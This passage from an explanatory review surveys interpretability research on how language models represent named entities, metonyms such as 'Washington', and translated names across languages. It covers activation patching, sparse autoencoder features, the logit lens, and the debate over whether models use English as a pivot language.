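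They also ran a prompt about "the state containing Oakland" and found the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most direct evidence that the answer depends on a representation of an entity the prompt doesn't name. In similar swaps with places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

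The experiment doesn't fully test whether the name and the description lead to the same representation, because both prompts describe a state without naming it. The label "Texas" implies that the same features also respond to other texts about the state, but a direct test would take the features from "The capital of California is" and insert them into the Dallas prompt. The example was also selected from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

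Earlier work found such hidden steps to varying degrees in different contexts. In the previous section, knowledge edits that carried over to every alias did not carry over to any of the descriptions, which shows one way a model can fail at these steps. Metonyms could cause a similar failure, because the model must combine "Washington" with its context before it can identify the government.

### A test with four Washingtons

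A set of matched sentences could show how a model handles "Washington". The name comes last in the following examples, so a left-to-right model has already processed the context when it reaches the name. The right-hand column gives the title of the person in charge, which differs between the first three senses.

| Sense | Sentence | Person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| City | The tourists photographed every museum in Washington | Mayor |
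| US government | The ambassador received a formal protest from Washington | President |
| State | The hikers crossed the river from Oregon into Washington | Governor |
| Person | The troops at Valley Forge took orders from Washington | None |

A real test would need dozens of sentences for each sense of "Washington". Otherwise, a result attributed to the government sense could come from another word in the sentence, such as "ambassador". The test would also need versions of the sentences that replace "Washington" with "the US government", "the United States", "London" and a meaningless "X".

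The first measurement would compare hidden states. Let s be the cosine similarity between two of them, and let G be the hidden state for "the US government" in the sentence about the protest. W and L are the hidden states for "Washington" and "London", each in the protest sentence (gov) and in the museum sentence (city). A useful score is then

D = [s(W_gov, G) − s(L_gov, G)] − [s(W_city, G) − s(L_city, G)]

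The first bracket measures how much closer "Washington" is to the US government than "London" is when both names stand for governments. Subtracting the London value removes the similarity that comes only from the sentence. The second bracket measures the same difference when both names stand for cities. It is included because even as a city, Washington has more to do with the US government than London has.

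Suppose the four similarities, in the order of the formula, are 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Both brackets equal 0.10, so D is zero, and "Washington" is equally close to the US government in both senses. If the third value were 0.53 instead, D would be 0.07, meaning that the context had moved "Washington" towards the US government, not just towards governments in general.

In the second measurement, a researcher would use activation patching to copy the hidden state for "Washington" from each sentence into the position of "X" in "The person in charge of X is the". If the model completed the prompt with "mayor", "president" and "governor" for the first three sentences, it would have separated those senses by the time it processed the name. "Mayor" in all three would suggest that the hidden state mainly represents the city at that point, while "president" for both the city and the government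 would suggest that the model had merged them.

The control names would show whether "president" comes from knowledge about Washington or from the context. "London" in the protest sentence should lead to "prime minister". If the meaningless "X" also led to "president", the context alone would be enough to produce that answer. Testing for George Washington, the person, requires a different prompt, such as "X was born in", for which "Virginia" would be correct.

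The same approach could test whether the model distinguishes the government from the country. With the hidden state for "the United States" in place of X, the model should complete "The land area of X is" with the country's area. If the hidden state for "Washington" in the protest sentence produced the same figure, the model would be treating the metonym as another name for the country. That would be enough to identify who sent the protest, but not to distinguish the country from its government.

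The third measurement would adapt the swap from Texas to California. After the protest sentence, the prompt would continue, "The country whose government sent it is". A researcher would find features for the United States in sentences that name it directly, then suppress them while the model processes this prompt and activate the matching features for the United Kingdom. If the answer changed to "the United Kingdom", the model would be using the same representation for the metonym as for the direct name. If it didn't change, the model might have a separate route for the metonym, or the researcher might have missed some features.

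The swap should leave certain facts about the city unchanged, such as which river runs through it. If the model began to place Washington's museums on the Thames, the intervention would have affected the city as well as the government, and the features might stand for a loose collection of American things.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the test with the name at the start, as in "Washington sent the ambassador a formal protest". The hidden state at "Washington" can't distinguish the senses here, so the researcher would have to measure at the verb, the end of the sentence and the full stop instead. News reports often put the name first, as in "Washington said", so this version is closer to the text a model would process in practice.

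## Do translations of a name activate the same internal concept?

A model learns the name "the United States" mostly from English text and "美国" mostly from Chinese text, so it could represent the country separately for each name. Researchers have looked for a connection between the two names mainly by studying features, since a feature can respond to one particular named thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described in their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet.

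Translations of the bridge's name would share an internal concept in a strong sense if one feature responded to the name in English, Russian and Chinese, and the model's answers in all three languages depended on that feature. Most experiments have tested this with ordinary words such as "small" and "book", so it is uncertain how far their results apply to names.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

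Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Their graphs of the model's computation had separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word to apply it to, and the language of the answer. The features for small size and for antonyms were largely the same in all three languages, and together they led to features for large size. The language features responded to cues such as an opening quotation mark in a French context, and in that case made a French answer more likely.

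Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. But only 10 remained in all three graphs after the researchers pruned each graph to its most influential features. A feature can therefore be active in every language and still contribute little to the answer in some of them. Similarly, a feature for the United States might be active at "美国" while the model's answer depends mostly on something else.

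They then replaced one group of features at a time to see whether the answer changed as the graphs predicted.

| Part changed | Features suppressed | Features activated | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonyms | Synonyms | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Word | Small size | Heat | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | The prompt's language | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

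The features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts, but they also produced suitable answers in French and Chinese. This would be hard to explain if the model had an unrelated concept of heat for each language.

To change the operation, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at up to six times their normal strength. The answer changed at about four times normal in all three languages, so the features seem to have a similar effect in each. But activation this strong doesn't occur in ordinary use and may make the features look more influential than they normally are.

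### From one word to whole paragraphs

A single adjective can't show how common shared features are. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. If A is the set of active features for the English version and B the set for the Chinese one, their measure is

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

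Suppose 100 features are active in English and 80 in Chinese, and 45 are active in both. There are then 135 distinct features, so the overlap is 45/135, or 0.33. Some features are active in almost any text, so the team also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Translations shared the most features in the middle layers. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, which makes sense because the first layers assemble words from tokens and the last layers choose tokens in a particular language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share a script. Haiku is a lightweight model from 2024, so the larger models of 2026 should share more if this trend continues, but a comparison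 of two models can't establish that it does.

For names, the length of the text may matter more than the size of the model. In a preliminary follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that translations overlap more as the samples get longer. To check whether this was because longer samples contain more accidental matches, they compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. The last sentences usually overlapped more, even though they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. They concluded that the model probably builds up a fuller understanding as it reads, and that this understanding is more similar across languages.

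A name is only a few tokens long, so the overlap between whole paragraphs may overstate the overlap between two translations of a name, especially near the beginning of a text. The measure also counts every feature equally. Two paragraphs about a trade dispute could share hundreds of features for tariffs, negotiations and exports even if the model used different features for "the United States" and "美国".

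### Does sharing depend on the mix of languages in training?

Anthropic doesn't publish the training data for Claude, so outsiders can't tell how its shared features depend on the amount of text in each language. To study this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. The main ones had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally. They trained another model without any English.

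To find features, they used cross-layer transcoders, the same tool that Lindsey and colleagues had used. An ordinary transcoder approximates the output of the feed-forward block in a single layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the hidden state at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and of every later one. If h_ℓ is the input to the feed-forward block at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

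z_ℓ = ReLU(W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The approximate output of the block at layer k then combines the features from that layer and all earlier ones:

m̂_k = Σ D_{ℓ→k} z_ℓ + c_k, summed over the layers ℓ ≤ k

Each matrix D_{ℓ→k} determines what the features from layer ℓ contribute at layer k. Training penalises both the difference between m̂_k and the block's real output and having many features active at once. With this design, one feature can represent information used in several layers, where ordinary transcoders might need a new feature in each layer. This makes it easier to trace a path from the input to the answer.

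The method doesn't explain attention, however. In the experiment with "small", the antonym features seem to have affected the answer partly by changing which tokens the attention heads used, and the graphs can't show that step.

Harrasse and colleagues gave each feature a multilingual score using entropy, the formula that Sakata and colleagues applied to ambiguous names. Here each p is one language's share of the text samples that activate the feature, and the team rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, one active equally often in French and German only scores 0.43, and one active equally often in all five languages scores 1.

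The average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The pattern was similar for every mixture of languages, and in the model without English the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. A shared space can therefore form without English, but the shared space in an English-dominated model may still be closer to English. The smallest models, which had only four layers, didn't have the rise and fall, so the pattern may require a minimum number of layers.

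A high multilingual score doesn't prove that a feature represents the same concept in each language. Harrasse and colleagues found that some early features respond mostly to one token but also to unrelated tokens, which can make them look multilingual. They reduced this problem by calculating the score from the 100 samples in which each feature was most active. Names pose a further difficulty because the transcoders for the main models had about 25,000 features per layer to cover five languages, too few to give every well-known entity its own feature.

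### Changing the language near the end

If the middle layers represent an answer in a form that several languages share, later layers must turn it into a word in the right language. Harrasse and colleagues found a small number of features in the late layers that were each active on at least half of the tokens in a particular language. These features relied mainly on language information already available in the early layers.

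The team set the late features for one language to zero and added those for another, using values from a translated prompt. Words in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but to make the correct word come first, the team usually had to change more features or try different strengths. Lindsey and colleagues had changed the answer's language by replacing features in the first few layers of Claude. The two results are compatible if early features detect the language and late features use that information to choose a word.

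In some cases, a translation did not activate the shared concept. In the model trained on 90% English, questions about the opposite of "men" activated a group of features for men and women in most of the languages, but not in Arabic. When the researchers added these features to the Arabic prompt, the model answered correctly, so it could evidently use the concept in Arabic. In models trained on at most 50% English, the Arabic prompt activated these features too.

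Part of the reason may be the way the tokenizer splits Arabic words. For example, it split the word for "the radar" into three pieces that don't match its meaningful parts. In languages whose words were split more, the tokens tended to be more weakly connected to the features needed for the answer (correlation −0.82). Arabic names for foreign people and companies could have the same problem, since many are rare transliterations that a tokenizer would probably split into small pieces.

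### Features for a single language

Andrylie and colleagues looked for features that are active in one language and largely inactive in others. They used sparse autoencoders with about two million features across all layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and compared 15 languages. They found 540 language-specific features, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by at least nine languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

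Suppressing the features for a language made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on other languages. Activating the features could make the model write in that language. These features therefore help determine the output language, like the late features in Harrasse and colleagues' models.

More than 540 of the two million features may distinguish between languages, because the search counted only features that were active very often. To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens in a language and in at least 98% of the text samples. A feature that responded only to the name "美国" would be too rare to meet either condition, because most Chinese sentences don't mention the United States. The model could have thousands of features for Chinese names alone, and this search would miss them all.

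### How shared concepts form during training

The studies described so far examined fully trained models. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) tracked how representations of concepts change during training in BLOOM, a family of multilingual models whose developers published copies saved at different stages. It proposes that a model first learns separate representations for "house", "casa" and "Haus", and later merges them because a shared representation uses less of its limited capacity.

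To test this, researchers chose 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy", from the dictionary database WordNet. For each sense, they collected English sentences that contained it and 1,000 that did not, then machine-translated them all. They scored every neuron in BLOOM-560M, a model with 24 layers, by how well its activation separated the two groups of sentences in each language.

By the end of training, about 83 of the top 500 neurons for a concept in one language were also among the top 500 in another. That is far more than two random selections would share in a model of this size, but most of the top neurons still differed between languages. If names behaved in the same way, a search for a country's neurons using its English name would miss most of the neurons that best detect its Chinese name.

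The location of the shared neurons changed too. Early in training, the first layer contained the most concept neurons, probably because a word's tokens are enough to recognise it there. These early neurons overlapped little across languages. Later, substantial overlap developed in layers 10 to 17. Over the same period, the language being processed became harder to identify from the hidden states in many of these layers. After 1,000 training steps, a probe identified the language well in every layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer and declined again in the middle of the model, before recovering towards the end.

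Riemenschneider and Frank also tested how these neurons affect the text a model generates. They set BLOOM-560M's top 500 neurons for a concept to their typical values and had the model generate text without a prompt. They selected the neurons for earthquakes using Spanish sentences. After 10,000 training steps, the model produced Spanish text about tremors and volcanoes. After 400,000 steps, with neurons selected again from Spanish sentences, it produced an English text about earthquakes in Japan.

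The change to English suggests that the later neurons represent the topic more than the Spanish language, but the result is less clear for Chinese. With neurons found from Chinese sentences about earthquakes, the late model wrote in English that a city and its infrastructure faced no obvious risk, which is only loosely related to earthquakes. Riemenschneider and Frank counted the languages of the generated texts for all 200 concepts, but their evidence about the topics comes mainly from a few examples.

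### Moving a concept between translation prompts

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest test of whether models represent language and concept separately. It used activation patching to copy hidden states from a source prompt into a target prompt. Each prompt gave Llama 2 7B five examples to establish the two languages, then asked it to translate a word.

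In the main experiment, the source prompt asked for a translation from German to Italian, and the target prompt asked for a translation from French to Chinese of a word with a different meaning. If the source word meant "book" and the target word meant "lemon", the correct answers would be "libro" and "柠檬". The researchers ran both prompts, copied the hidden state at the last token of the source prompt into the same position in the target prompt, and let the model finish. They did this for one layer at a time, with 200 pairs of prompts.

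| Layer of the copied state | Typical answer to the target prompt | Language | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Target (Chinese) | Target (lemon) |
| 12–16 | limone | Source (Italian) | Target (lemon) |
| 17–31 | libro | Source (Italian) | Source (book) |

Copying the hidden state in the early layers made no difference, so the state there contained nothing specific to the language or the word. From layer 12, the copied state encoded Italian as the output language. The word's meaning had not yet reached the last token, so the model still took "lemon" from the target prompt and produced "limone". By layer 17, the copied state encoded both the language and the meaning.

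"Limone" appears in neither prompt and is the answer to neither task, so the model must have combined the language from one prompt with the concept from the other. This middle stage was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that those models compute the language and the concept in layers that overlap more.

Dumas and colleagues then did the opposite, changing the concept but keeping the language. They copied the hidden states from the last token of the German word for "book" to the last token of the French word for "lemon", at a chosen layer and all later ones. The model answered with the Chinese word for "book" when the copying began at any layer from 0 to 15. When it began later, the end of the prompt had already received the information about the lemon, so the change came too late.

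### Averaging a word over five languages

Two explanations fit these exchanges. The hidden state for the German word might contain a concept that all languages share, or a specifically German concept that the model can translate into Chinese. To distinguish between these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the same word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt.

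Suppose that the hidden state for a word in language i is the sum of a concept part c, which is the same in every language, and a language part lᵢ:

hᵢ = c + lᵢ

The average over k languages is then

(1/k) Σ hᵢ = c + (1/k) Σ lᵢ

Averaging the representations across languages leaves the concept part unchanged and blends the language parts. If each language had its own unrelated version of the concept, the average would be a mixture that the model might not be able to translate.

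The model translated the averaged states and gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than when it received the state from German alone. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples did not produce this improvement, so the benefit came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues compare it to a majority vote, in which a clear representation in some languages compensates for a poor one in others. One reason could be ambiguity. For example, the German word "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock, but its Spanish and Chinese translations usually show which is meant.

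The improvement is harder to interpret because Chinese was both one of the five languages in the average and the language of the answer. The average therefore included the hidden state for the correct answer, which might have raised that word's probability. In another experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by leaving English words out of the average and inserting the averaged states into a prompt that asked for a definition in English. The resulting definitions were about as close to reference definitions as those the model wrote when given the English word, or closer. States from a single language also worked, but averages over several did slightly better.

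The main result held for six other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual. The result rules out completely separate concepts for each language, but the concepts need not be identical. If the Russian and Spanish representations of "book" were merely close to each other and far from those of other objects, their average would still be closer to "book" than to "lemon", and the model could translate it correctly. The small differences between them might still matter for tasks harder than translating a common noun.

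### Shared letters or a shared entity?

The test words in these experiments came from a list of 200 things that are easy to picture, such as "cloud" and "ant". Dumas and colleagues excluded words whose translations began with the same token in the languages they compared, because otherwise they could not have told which language the model was about to use. The same rule would exclude many names. "Paris" is spelled the same in English, French and German, so a model that treats it alike in all three may only be responding to identical tokens.

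Different scripts remove the shared letters, but other similarities can remain.

| Names | What they have in common | What could make their representations similar |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" in English and French | Spelling | The same tokens |
| "America" and "Америка" | Sound | Knowledge of which Cyrillic and Latin letters correspond |
| "United States" and "Соединённые Штаты" | The meaning of each word | Shared concepts of "united" and "states" |
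| "United States" and "美国" | Neither spelling nor literal meaning | Knowledge that both are names for the country |

The last pair is the most informative, although the character for "country" in "美国" could still activate general features for countries. A test must therefore compare "美国" with the names of other countries, such as "德国" (Germany). Pairs within one alphabet can also be informative. Germany is "Deutschland" in German and "Niemcy" in Polish, and neither name resembles the English one.

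There is some evidence that spelling affects sharing. Riemenschneider and Frank compared concept neurons across 41 combinations of language and script and found that languages with the same script tended to form groups, with a marked difference between those that use the Latin alphabet and those that don't. Their machine translations may have contributed to this, because a sentence about an earthquake could keep a name such as "Richter" in every language that uses the Latin alphabet. But spelling can't explain the whole pattern, because Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, related languages of southern India, were also similar to one another although each has its own script.

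Shared letters can also be misleading within a language. In one of their models, Harrasse and colleagues found features that linked the Arabic word "qalb", meaning "heart", to an older sense of "change" or "transformation". They took this as evidence that the model had recovered a historical connection, but related Arabic words usually share root consonants, so the model might have connected them through spelling instead.

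### How much of the evidence concerns names?

None of these studies reports a separate result for the names of people, states or organisations. The closest case is a prompt by Harrasse and colleagues that listed the days of the week for the model to continue. The prompt activated shared features in the middle layers, but weekdays are a short and very common sequence that a model can memorise in every language. The paragraphs that Lindsey and colleagues translated presumably contained some names, but their overlap score does not separate names from the rest of the text.

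Direct evidence for a name in several scripts comes mainly from a single case, the neuron that ranked first for "Paris" in Qwen2.5-7B. Fierro and colleagues, whose work Dumas and colleagues summarise, provide less direct evidence from factual recall, which often involves named entities. They found that multilingual models handle much of this recall in the same way whatever the language. They also found that the language and the content of the answer enter the hidden state at different layers, though in the opposite order from the translation task. The separation between language and concept thus seems to extend beyond common nouns, but where it can be observed depends on the task.

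The patching experiment could test names directly if researchers prompted the model for a fact instead of a translation. They would copy the hidden state for "美国" from a Chinese sentence to the position of "Germany" in "The capital of Germany is". If the answer changed from "Berlin" to "Washington", the state copied from the Chinese name would have let the model recall a fact about the United States in English. The same test with "Америка" would need a control for transliteration, such as an invented country called "Зубровия". The model could convert that name to "Zubrovia" letter by letter but would have no capital to recall for it.

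Ambiguous names would make the test stricter. English uses "Georgia" for both a country and a US state, but Russian calls the country "Грузия" and the state "Джорджия". In a prompt about the capital of "Georgia", copying in the model's representation of "Грузия" should lead to "Tbilisi", and copying in that of "Джорджия" should lead to "Atlanta". Only "Джорджия" sounds much like the English name, so a model that relied on sound would tend to get the state right and the country wrong.

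## Is the shared representation really English?

The patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues suggest that a model can represent a concept separately from the language of its answer. But a representation shared by several languages may still be closer to one of them than to the others. Most models learn mainly from English text, and a popular account holds that they use English as a pivot language, translating other languages into English, working out the answer there and translating it back. If names worked this way, "美国" and "Vereinigte Staaten" would both turn into "United States" partway through the model, and a researcher could look for the English name alone.

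### Reading a word from the middle of a model

Much of the evidence for this account comes from the logit lens, which reads the hidden state h from an earlier layer as if it were the last one. It uses the model's unembedding matrix U, whose rows are vectors for the tokens in the vocabulary:

p = softmax(U h)

Multiplying U by h gives every token t a score zₜ, called a logit. Softmax then makes each token's probability proportional to e^zₜ, so a token whose score is 2 points higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely. The method needs no extra training because it reuses part of the model.

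In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) give Llama-2-7B a prompt that lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" ("flower") with the translation left blank. After the last layer, the most likely next token is "花", the correct Chinese word. In the middle layers it is "flower", although the task involves no English.

### From "fleur" to "flower" to "花"

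Llama-2 is a good model for testing whether the shared representation is English, because about 90% of its training text is English and only 0.13% is Chinese. Wendler and colleagues gave it three tasks: translating a word, repeating a word, and filling a gap in a sentence, such as "A ___ is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens". For Chinese, they used 139 words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens in both Chinese and English. They also tested German, French and Russian, but left out words that start with the same token as their English translation.

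All three sizes of Llama-2 went through the same phases when translating into Chinese or filling a gap in a Chinese sentence. In the largest, which has 80 layers, no word stood out in layers 1 to 40. The entropy of the lens's probabilities was about 14 bits there, close to the maximum of 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In layers 41 to 70, entropy fell to 1 or 2 bits and the English word was the most probable. The Chinese word became more probable than the English one only in the last ten layers.

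English had less of a lead in the repetition task, where the probability of the Chinese word rose at the same time as that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suggest tokenization may be the reason. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones, and the detour through English seems smaller when a language has its own token for a word.

They did not conclude that Llama-2 translates into English, because the lens detects only the part of a hidden state that points towards output words. Suppose that a vector r is perpendicular to every row of U. Then Ur = 0, and

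U(h + r) = Uh

so the lens gives the same reading for h and h + r, even if they differ greatly. No direction in Llama-2 is exactly perpendicular to all the word vectors, but some have little effect on the scores. To estimate how much the lens misses, the team measured how closely hidden states align with the word vectors, relative to how closely those vectors align with one another. In the largest model, this value stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as Chinese took over.

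Most of the hidden state in the middle layers therefore does something other than specify the next word. Wendler and colleagues propose that these layers operate on concepts, and that each concept lies nearest to its English word because it appeared mostly in English during training. They see English as a pivot more in meaning than in actual words.

### Changing other languages with English

The lens can show only that a hidden state resembles an English word. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested whether English can also change what a model writes in another language. They took the hidden states of Llama-3 for "Good" and "Bad", subtracted one from the other, and added a multiple γ of the difference to the hidden states for a Spanish or Chinese text:

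h′ = h + γ(h_Good − h_Bad)

This made the model continue the text more positively, and reversing the difference made the continuation more negative. The English words worked about as well as "Bueno" and "Malo" did for Spanish, or their Chinese equivalents for Chinese. Fluency and relevance usually changed little. Wu and colleagues call the shared space a semantic hub, after a theory that one region of the brain combines information from different senses.

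In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used the same kind of intervention to make four models write about a given topic. They chose 72 target words, such as "animal", with ten example sentences for each in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. An attempt succeeded if the model used the target word in coherent text in the requested language. English appeared to have an advantage, since vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in.

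Schut and colleagues argue that a neutral space would respond equally well to vectors from every language. But a model trained mostly on English may represent English sentences more precisely. English would then provide a cleaner vector for the same concept, and so have an advantage even in a neutral space.

They also applied the logit lens to sentences that the models wrote freely, and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. For Mandarin, it did so for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, whose developers trained it on 23 languages. The type of word mattered too. As Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English equivalent appeared before "du" or "le". If Llama had composed the whole sentence in English first, "the"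 should have appeared too.

Their experiment with capital cities comes closest to testing named entities. They mixed the hidden states for the same question in two languages, such as "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch translation:

h_mix = α h_Dutch + (1 − α) h_English

Such a mixture should keep whatever the languages share, as should the averages that Dumas and colleagues took over five languages. Accuracy on the mixtures generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages, with no collapse in the middle. The models also tended to answer in English.

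The result suggests that the languages share a representation of the fact, but it is weaker evidence about names, because "Canada" and "Ottawa" are spelled the same in Dutch and English. Capitals such as Vienna, which is "Wenen" in Dutch, would be a harder test.

### Models that learned mainly from other languages

If English stands out only because it dominates the training text, a different mix of languages should change the result. Wu and colleagues found that it did in Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese. When the model processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese words.

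BLOOM, whose training text is more evenly divided among languages, did not clearly favour any language in its middle layers. The tokens nearest to its hidden states there were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Yet Wu and colleagues compared 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences and found that translations were closer to each other in these layers than unrelated sentences were. Languages can therefore share a representation that the logit lens can't decode into words in any of them.

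The country where a model was developed does not reliably predict its intermediate language. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, found a bias towards English in the early and middle layers of Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B, but none in BLOOM. Retraining only the final layers of both models, 3–5% of their parameters, raised the share of answers in the requested language to over 98%. This fits the idea that a model selects its output language late, after most of the computation for the answer.

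*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of the same size trained on different amounts of Japanese. The table shows which language the logit lens favoured in the middle layers.

| Model | Training text | When writing Japanese | When writing French | When writing Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 90% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
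| Swallow | Llama-2, then further training on 90% Japanese text | English and Japanese | English, some Japanese | English, some Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mainly Japanese | Mainly English | Mainly Japanese |

LLM-jp is the most informative of the three. It was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese, and its middle layers favoured whichever was more closely related to the output language. So the intermediate language, if there is one, can vary between tasks within the same model.

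Zhong and colleagues also looked at a few questions whose answers depend on culture, such as the month the school year starts in Japan. They report that the middle layers first leaned towards an answer from the culture of the intermediate language, and that later layers corrected it. If this holds more widely, the dominant language affects what a model represents as well as which words lie nearby, but so few questions can't establish that.

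### Three methods, one hidden state

The strength of the English signal also depends on how researchers look for it. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods, including the ordinary (raw) logit lens, to the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages.

Another was the tuned lens, which tries to correct for the fact that middle layers may encode information differently from the last one. For each layer, researchers train a matrix A and a vector b to predict the final hidden state from the current one, and only then apply the unembedding matrix:

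p = softmax(U(Ah + b))

Wendler and colleagues had deliberately avoided this method. It is trained to predict the model's final output, which is "花" in their example, so it could learn to skip "flower" even if the model used English as an intermediate step.

The third method doesn't use words at all. Bayazit and colleagues collected hidden states from texts in each language and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each set, which describes where the states for that language are centred and how widely they spread. Together, these distributions form a Gaussian mixture model. If N(h; μ, Σ) is the density at h of a distribution with centre μ and spread Σ, the probability that h belongs to language ℓ is

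q(ℓ) = N(h; μ_ℓ, Σ_ℓ) / Σₖ N(h; μₖ, Σₖ)

where the sum in the denominator covers all the candidate languages. If the densities at h were 6 for French, 3 for English and 1 for Turkish, the probabilities would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

One set of tests had the models translate single words between languages other than English and used the logit lens to track the correct word in every candidate language. The English word was a strong competitor in Llama-2-7B, weaker in Aya-23-8B and weakest in Apertus-8B. The last two are both highly multilingual models. In Apertus-8B, the word in the target language also became the strongest candidate earlier.

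The other tests used whole questions in ten languages from INCLUDE, a collection about regional knowledge, and none of the prompts was in English. Bayazit and colleagues applied the two lenses by generating short continuations from the middle layers, then used a separate program to identify the language of each. The raw lens gave English much more weight than the other methods did, while the tuned lens mostly favoured the language of the question.

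The Gaussian method also gave more weight to the question's language and less to English than the raw lens did. The two methods disagreed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers. The Gaussian method also detected mixing between languages in much earlier layers. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, it showed that the hidden states stopped clearly resembling a single language near the start of the model and became distinct again in the middle to late layers, while the lens readings generally changed later.

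Even so, the geometric results for Aya-23 showed some sign of English. In some of its layers, the hidden states for many questions in other languages were most similar to those for English text. In Apertus, when a state most resembled a language other than the question's, that language was almost never English. Apertus's hidden states had probably lost much of the information that identifies a particular language, so the closest match was weak evidence of which language the model was using. It seems unlikely that Apertus was translating the questions into various other languages.

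Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right, because nobody has an independent record of the language a model uses internally. They also didn't test any interventions, and all but one of their models had at most 9 billion parameters, with the exception only slightly larger. The geometric method is also biased, because it is fitted to hidden states produced while a model reads each language. A state could contain a concept closest to the word "flower" and still carry many traces of the French text around it. The lens would then classify the state as English and the Gaussian method would classify it as French, and each would be correct about a different part of the state.

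### Translation, neutral concepts or an artefact?

These results leave three possible explanations. One is that models translate into English, which would explain why "flower" comes before "花" and why English vectors can steer text in other languages. But translation doesn't explain why French articles and prepositions have no English precursors, or how BLOOM can give translations similar representations even though these don't decode into any readable language.

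Wu and colleagues also found English words where there was nothing to translate. In Llama-2's intermediate layers, the representation of a comma in a Python list was close to the word "and". When the vision-language model LLaVA processed single-colour patches of an image, the nearest word was sometimes the English name of that colour, in some layers more than 20% of the time. These representations are better described as lying near English words than as translations of a comma or a patch of red into English.

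Language-neutral concepts that happen to lie near English words can explain both findings. They also fit the reversal in Baichuan-2, since the nearest words would be from the language most common in the training data. Explaining why English steering vectors work better requires an extra assumption, such as that the model represents English sentences more precisely. This account is also hard to disprove unless someone specifies how near to English a concept has to be. If Zhong and colleagues' observation about culture is reliable, the concepts themselves would be less neutral than the account suggests.

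The English might also be largely a product of the logit lens. This would explain why other methods find less of it in the same hidden states, and why the difference depends on the model. But a lens that was only biased towards English should produce various English words, whereas Wendler and colleagues consistently found the correct translation. Such a bias also wouldn't explain the steering results, which don't use the lens.

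The evidence so far best supports a combination of the last two explanations. Models share concepts across languages, these concepts are closest to the dominant training language, and the raw logit lens exaggerates how much of the hidden state is English.

### Models that reason in writing

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can write those steps in English even when the question is in another language. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, gave Qwen-3-8B a set of science questions in Japanese, and only 34% of its written reasoning contained any kana, the script that distinguishes Japanese from Chinese. The language of the written reasoning doesn't show which language the hidden states resemble.

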